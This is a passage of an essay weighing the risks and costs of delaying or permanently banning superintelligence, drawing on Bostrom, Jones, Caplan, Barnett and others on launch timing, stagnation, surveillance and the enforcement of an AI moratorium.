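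The delay in the middle row is an attractive compromise. It cuts the total risk by more than half, and people alive now can still expect to live about a thousand years on average if Bostrom's assumptions are right. But those years would be shared very unequally. At the model's constant death rate, about a quarter of the people now alive would die during an 11-year delay, and most of them would be old or sick. Bostrom argues that a society that gives priority to its worst-off members should therefore launch sooner.

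Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. One reader concluded that the simplest model would also approve of killing 97 percent of people to give the other 3 percent very long lives. That seems monstrous, though it is arguably better than a 97 percent chance of extinction, because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom replied that the simplest model ignores fairness and much else, and was never meant to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He also thinks there may be moral reasons to treat deliberate killing differently from allowing a technology to develop. His reply answers the charge that he endorses such killing, but the example still shows why nobody should use life expectancy alone to choose a launch date.

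Häggström also objects that the paper does not mention consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to consent would amount to a ban, but wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone takes the risk. Bostrom had told other readers that an analysis of the tradeoffs can inform a decision whoever makes it, just as a patient can study the odds before deciding on surgery. But unlike a patient who refuses surgery, someone who refuses to gamble on superintelligence will still share the outcome if a company or government goes ahead.

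### Growth against extinction

A superintelligence might also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones compared that benefit with the risk of extinction. In his model, society uses an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction in every year of use, so society has to choose when to stop using it, whereas Bostrom asks when to start.

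Let g be the yearly growth that AI brings and d the yearly risk of extinction. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as the value of the extra consumption exceeds the expected loss of life. Society should therefore stop once people value a year of life at more than g/d times a year's consumption.

For example, suppose g is 10 percent, d is 1 percent, and people initially value a year of life at six times a year's consumption. They should stop when that multiple reaches ten. The multiple rises as they get richer, because extra goods come to matter less than staying alive. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, they should use the AI for 40 years. They would then be 55 times as rich and would have run a 33 percent risk of extinction.

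The answer changes greatly if the benefit of extra wealth falls faster as people get richer. On a standard curve, where each doubling of wealth adds half as much well-being as the one before, people should stop after about four and a half years, when they would be 57 percent richer and would have run a risk of about 4 percent. Bostrom notes this sensitivity in his summary of Jones's work and adds that people in the model would accept much more danger if AI also helped them live longer, because extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra goods do. Someone who cared only about the length of their own life would accept a one-time risk of up to 50 percent to double the years they had left.

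People who are already comfortable therefore have little reason to risk extinction for greater wealth. Longer life is a better reason to hurry, but Bostrom accepts that anti-aging treatments could come from specialized AI or ordinary medical research instead of superintelligence. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most people alive now could still expect to see it. A moratorium that allowed medical AI would make such a breakthrough more likely, and a breakthrough would make the delay less harmful.

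## Would a lasting ban itself be a catastrophe?

A temporary delay would do limited harm, but a permanent ban on advanced AI and molecular nanotechnology might itself be an existential catastrophe, even if everyone survived. One argument for this follows from the definition of existential catastrophe. Another concerns the police powers governments would need to enforce the ban.

### Surviving without developing

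A permanent ban could lead to what Bostrom in 2002 called a "crunch", in which people live on but never develop much further. In one of his examples, a religious or ecological movement comes to dominate the world, stops technological progress, and uses surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt. Bostrom thought a crunch much less likely than sudden extinction, but he added that crunches would deserve a closer look if technological development slowed substantially, as it might under a broad ban.

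In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) calls a similar outcome "permanent stagnation". Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, meaning close to the highest achievable productivity and control over nature. A mature civilization could build superintelligent machines and use molecular nanotechnology to improve human biology, so a ban that ruled out both forever would count as an existential catastrophe, however pleasant life remained.

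A footnote in the same paper narrows this conclusion. A civilization can be mature without using these technologies, as long as it could quickly develop them if it chose to. Stagnation is a catastrophe because the opportunity is permanently lost. People who kept a ban for ten thousand years because they still agreed with it would lose their potential only if they became unable to repeal it.

Bostrom takes this loss so seriously because of the number of lives involved. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, about 10¹⁶ people could still live here for a century each, a total of 10¹⁸ years of life. If humanity settled the reachable universe, he estimates that the total could be at least 10³⁴ years, or ten quadrillion times as many. By this measure, staying on Earth forever would be almost as bad as dying out tomorrow. But a ban on AI and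 nanotechnology might not keep people on Earth. The 10³⁴ figure counts only biological human beings, and Heninger expects progress in space travel to continue without AI.

The comparison also depends on Bostrom's explicit moral assumptions that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts equally whether the person already exists or might be born in a million years. Someone who cares only about extinction can reject the argument, because humanity survives a crunch. So can someone who thinks a billion years of decent lives on one planet would be a good future. *Existential risk is badly named*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that preventing extinction is a priority under most ethical views, while the importance of preventing stagnation depends much more on what kind of future a person considers desirable.

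If supporters of a ban discount permanent stagnation because it isn't extinction, they have to apply the same standard to AI. Some of the disasters they fear, such as a future in which people survive under the control of machines, aren't extinction either. Excluding those disasters reduces the risk that the ban is meant to prevent.

### The urn of inventions

The argument from enforcement draws on Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, gray ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

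Bostrom illustrates the danger with an alternative history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not explain the danger to colleagues without spreading the secret. If the government closed every physics department, the expelled students would try to work out why. After a few cities were destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, pay informants, raid homes and execute offenders on the spot. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, society breaks up into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

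Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means that governments cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes, no institution can reliably solve the worst problems between countries, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He sets the threshold for devastation far below existential catastrophe, at anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

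He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If it is true, he doubts that relinquishment could be a general solution. Stopping all invention everywhere is unrealistic, and he classes it as an existential catastrophe because it would mean permanent stagnation. He does favor giving up particularly dangerous lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium.

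### From the urn to the camera

Bostrom thinks that only extremely effective policing would work against the weapons that are easiest to make. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. If the police stopped 99.9 percent of them, about eight would still succeed. Civilization might survive if each of them destroyed a city, but not if each could destroy the world. Bostrom suggests that even if changing people's minds halved the number of such people, this kind of risk might fall by only 5 or 10 percent, because one person might be enough to cause the catastrophe.

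He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what effective policing could involve. Everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyzes the recordings as they arrive, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He estimates that at about $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1 percent of world output.

Policing within countries would not stop governments from using a dangerous technology themselves, or force a reluctant government to watch its own citizens. Bostrom counts the race to build superintelligence among these problems, and to solve them he looks to global governance strong enough to make every state cooperate. As long as only a few companies and governments can build superintelligence, preventing that race requires agreements among them and some way to check compliance. Monitoring everyone with wearable cameras would become necessary only if individuals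 could build it at home.

Critics of the hypothesis think free societies offer the best protection. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* assumes that humanity would be safe if it discovered every possible technology at once, so only some orders of discovery are dangerous. Progress on many fronts would then supply antidotes to dangerous inventions. The paper also argues that political liberty leads to technological progress. If both claims are right, a world government that policed research could leave humanity with fewer antidotes.

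Antidotes could realistically work against some threats. In the comments on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, its author points out that very good vaccines or protective equipment could deal with an engineered virus without mass surveillance. But the argument depends heavily on the assumption that all technologies together would be safe. Bostrom allows that attackers might keep their advantage even at technological maturity, and eighty years of progress have not produced a reliable defense against a large nuclear attack. Liberty also doesn't guarantee that an antidote will arrive before the threat it is meant to counter.

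One commenter fairly complains that the essay exaggerates what Bostrom recommends. Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance and world government, because he considers them well known, and he explicitly leaves open "whether these things would be desirable all-things-considered". He concludes that the hypothesis gives people one more reason to strengthen policing and global governance, though other reasons might outweigh it.

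He does worry that people will wait too long. Governments would need years to build a reliable surveillance system, but a dangerous discovery might leave them only days to act. They could build the system early and keep it on standby, though he admits that this would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", since anyone who seized control of the system could use it. One possible safeguard is to require permission from several independent parties before anyone can use it. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. That could be true, but a would-be tyrant could use the same argument to justify his own project.

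### A tyranny without neighbors

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks people who turn to world government for protection may create a greater danger. In a draft chapter on totalitarianism, which he quoted on Econlib in 2005, he noted that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China moved toward a market economy after Mao's death. Caplan thinks such a regime's survival depends mainly on succession. He also sees free neighboring countries as a threat to it, which a world government would not face because it would have no neighbors.

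In a later Econlib post (2008), Caplan guessed there was a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. According to a review of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the book containing his finished chapter, he also claims that totalitarian regimes are less likely to foresee disasters but in some ways better equipped to handle those they take seriously. A tyranny that enforced a ban on AI might therefore be good at finding secret laboratories but bad at noticing an unfamiliar danger.

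The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that nobody could escape a bad world government by moving to another country. Such emigration helped bring down East Germany's government in 1989.

A regime would find it very hard to reach that position. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, it would first have to dominate a large part of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government. It would then have to eliminate outside competitors and domestic resistance, and prevent political and social change. Preventing change may be the hardest, since even an unopposed dictator eventually needs a successor.

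A tyranny also meets the definition of an existential catastrophe only if nobody could ever overthrow it, or if it led to some other irreversible loss. Bostrom counts a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years as endurable, because humanity could recover. A thousand-year tyranny would be a horror for everyone who lived under it, but most of humanity's potential would remain if people eventually got free.

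Caplan's guess gives a rough idea of how much this risk might matter to the case for a ban. If the danger is spread evenly over the thousand years, 5 percent comes to about half a percentage point per century. If enforcing a ban made such a tyranny ten times as likely, and every such tyranny counted as existential, the ban would add nearly five points to the risk over a century. In the first break-even example, where the risk was 21.6 percent without a ban and 10 percent under a ban that held, the ban needed about a 63 percent chance of holding. If the risk under a ban that held were five points higher, the ban would need about a 75 percent chance. If it were 11.6 points higher, even a perfectly enforced ban would not lower the total risk.

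The risk of tyranny under a ban should be compared with the risk without one. AI could make tyranny more stable by letting a government watch everyone, as in the High-tech Panopticon. A ban on advanced AI would make that kind of control harder unless the enforcers exempted themselves.

### How much policing does a ban need?

Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that enforcing a pause would require a global government, which would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. She referred readers to Matthew Barnett's fuller argument in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. He thought that maintaining such a ban for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he called that conclusion uncertain.

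Barnett first argues that countries would be tempted to cheat on a ban. Governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, although most would gain by doing so, because each haven profits from its low taxes. A country that broke a ban on AI might profit far more. If some countries refused to join, the others might have to go to war with them.

Barnett also argued that human-level AI could become cheap to train. The human brain runs on about 12 watts, so human-level intelligence does not in principle require a data center. He suggested that developers might eventually train one with only about 10²⁴ computing operations, which cost around $1 million in 2023, and he expected better chips and algorithms to lower the cost further. Much of the work on algorithms happens in small experiments and published papers, so stopping it would mean policing what people normally regard as free speech.

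The speed of these improvements determines when inspectors would have to start searching homes. Suppose training a dangerous AI costs $1 billion today and a private individual can afford $1,000. The cost has to fall by a factor of a million before individuals could train one. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, how long that takes depends on how fast algorithms improve.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Chips | Years until an individual could afford it |
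|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | Keep getting cheaper | 7 |
| 1.5-fold | Keep getting cheaper | 20 |
| 1.5-fold | No cheaper | 34 |
| 1.1-fold | No cheaper | 145 |

The starting cost is invented, but the result is not very sensitive to it. A starting cost ten times higher would lengthen the wait in the first row by only about a year. To keep the danger out of private hands for a century, governments would have to hold the combined improvement in chips and algorithms below about 15 percent a year.

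In a reply to Belrose and Barnett published by AI Impacts, Heninger notes that regulation stopped most new nuclear power plants in the United States and disapproval stopped geoengineering experiments, without a police state in either case. He thinks preventing an invention is much easier than preventing people from copying an existing one. Innovation usually depends on a few cities with skilled workers, available capital and reliable laws, and when regulators crush such a cluster, it typically does not move abroad. He also expects algorithms to improve much more slowly during a long ban, as money and talent go to other industries.

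That last point could move the world from the top of the table toward the bottom. But nobody can build a nuclear plant at home, and few people would profit personally from cooling the planet. AI is already easier to copy and more profitable than either. Heninger's examples show that a narrow ban can work for decades without mass surveillance while the banned activity is large and conspicuous, but not that it would still work once the activity needed only equipment that fits on a desk.

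The policing a ban needs therefore depends on what it covers:

| What the ban covers | What authorities would have to watch | Main threat to liberty |
|---|---|---|
| Very large AI training runs | Chip factories and large data centers | Small for most people |
| Research on more efficient AI | Laboratories, publications and skilled researchers | Censorship and restrictions on scientists |
| Training or misusing AI on any computer | Private computers everywhere | Searches and constant surveillance |
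| Assembler research today | Laboratories with specialized microscopes | Inspection of much harmless science |
| Replicators, once assemblers are common | Possibly any small workshop | Constant surveillance |

A commenter on *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* also argued that a pause raises the risk of tyranny only slightly, because governments and their citizens would almost certainly end it before they accepted totalitarianism. Barnett answered that totalitarianism is not unusual, since about 26 percent of the world's people already live in closed autocracies. Both may be right. Democracies would probably let a ban lapse before they put cameras in every home, but a dictatorship that already had the cameras might keep the ban. If most governments did give up, the ban would fail through a leak, and premise 2 would be a bigger problem for its supporters than premise 4.

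Acting early may reduce the need for policing later. Peter Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that better algorithms, the spread of hardware and the release of dangerous models could make it very hard or impossible for governments to restrain AI. That point may pass without anyone knowing, so he recommends cheap measures now to preserve the option. Limiting the spread of chips while only a few companies make them would threaten liberty far less than trying to collect them from millions of homes.

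### A hundred-year moratorium

Suppose governments agree in 2027 to halt work on superintelligence for a hundred years. They set up an international agency with inspectors in every large data center and allow only the agency's laboratories to study dangerous models. The treaty requires the agency to report in 2127 on whether work can safely resume.

A century into the moratorium, nobody alive has trained a frontier model. The agency that enforces it employs thousands of people who would lose their jobs if it ended, and controls nearly all the evidence about whether the danger has passed. Even if its leaders are honest, people who have spent their lives guarding against a catastrophe will probably find the evidence of safety weaker than an outsider would. They can also point to a real problem, the overhang from a century of better chips, when they advise governments to wait another ten years.

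Matthew Barnett cites Germany as a precedent for the first step. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, it announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to close every reactor in the country. He also lists the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests as one that became lasting law. That example fits less well, since the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 and the 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests, but it shows that a temporary halt can change what people regard as normal. Barnett adds that the habits of a police state might outlast the ban, much as decades of communist rule still influence how people vote in eastern Germany.

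Even an entrenched ban is not necessarily permanent. Suppose that governments review the moratorium every ten years after 2127. If they have a 20 percent chance of ending it at each review, the moratorium has only about an 11 percent chance of surviving ten reviews. If the agency's lobbying cuts the chance of ending it to 2 percent per review, the moratorium has an 82 percent chance of surviving ten reviews but only a 13 percent chance of surviving a hundred. But if each renewal makes the next one easier, so that the chance of ending the moratorium starts at 20 percent and halves at every review, there is about a 65 percent chance that governments never end it.

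Bostrom expected the first pattern more than the second. He wrote in 2012 that the longer a plateau in technology lasts, the more likely something is to break it, by either restarting progress or causing a collapse. He made an exception for regimes that might make their overthrow impossible through constant surveillance or mind-altering drugs. The agency in this example can count chips and close data centers, but it cannot stop a newspaper from calling for repeal or a government from voting for it. An agency that also monitored every home could probably stop both.

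The treaty could include safeguards that make entrenchment less likely. The moratorium could expire unless a large majority of countries voted to renew it, and scientists outside the agency could have access to its evidence. Member states could keep control of their armed forces and have the right to withdraw after giving notice. Each of these safeguards would also make the moratorium easier to break too soon. For example, a government could use the right to withdraw to build a superintelligence before anyone knew how to make one safe.

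Bostrom noted in 2002 that if a good future has to include as many as possible of the people alive now, a delay of eighty years could itself be an existential catastrophe. He left open whether to define a good future that way. Under that definition, even a moratorium that ended on time could be a catastrophe, because almost everyone alive in 2027 would be dead by 2127.
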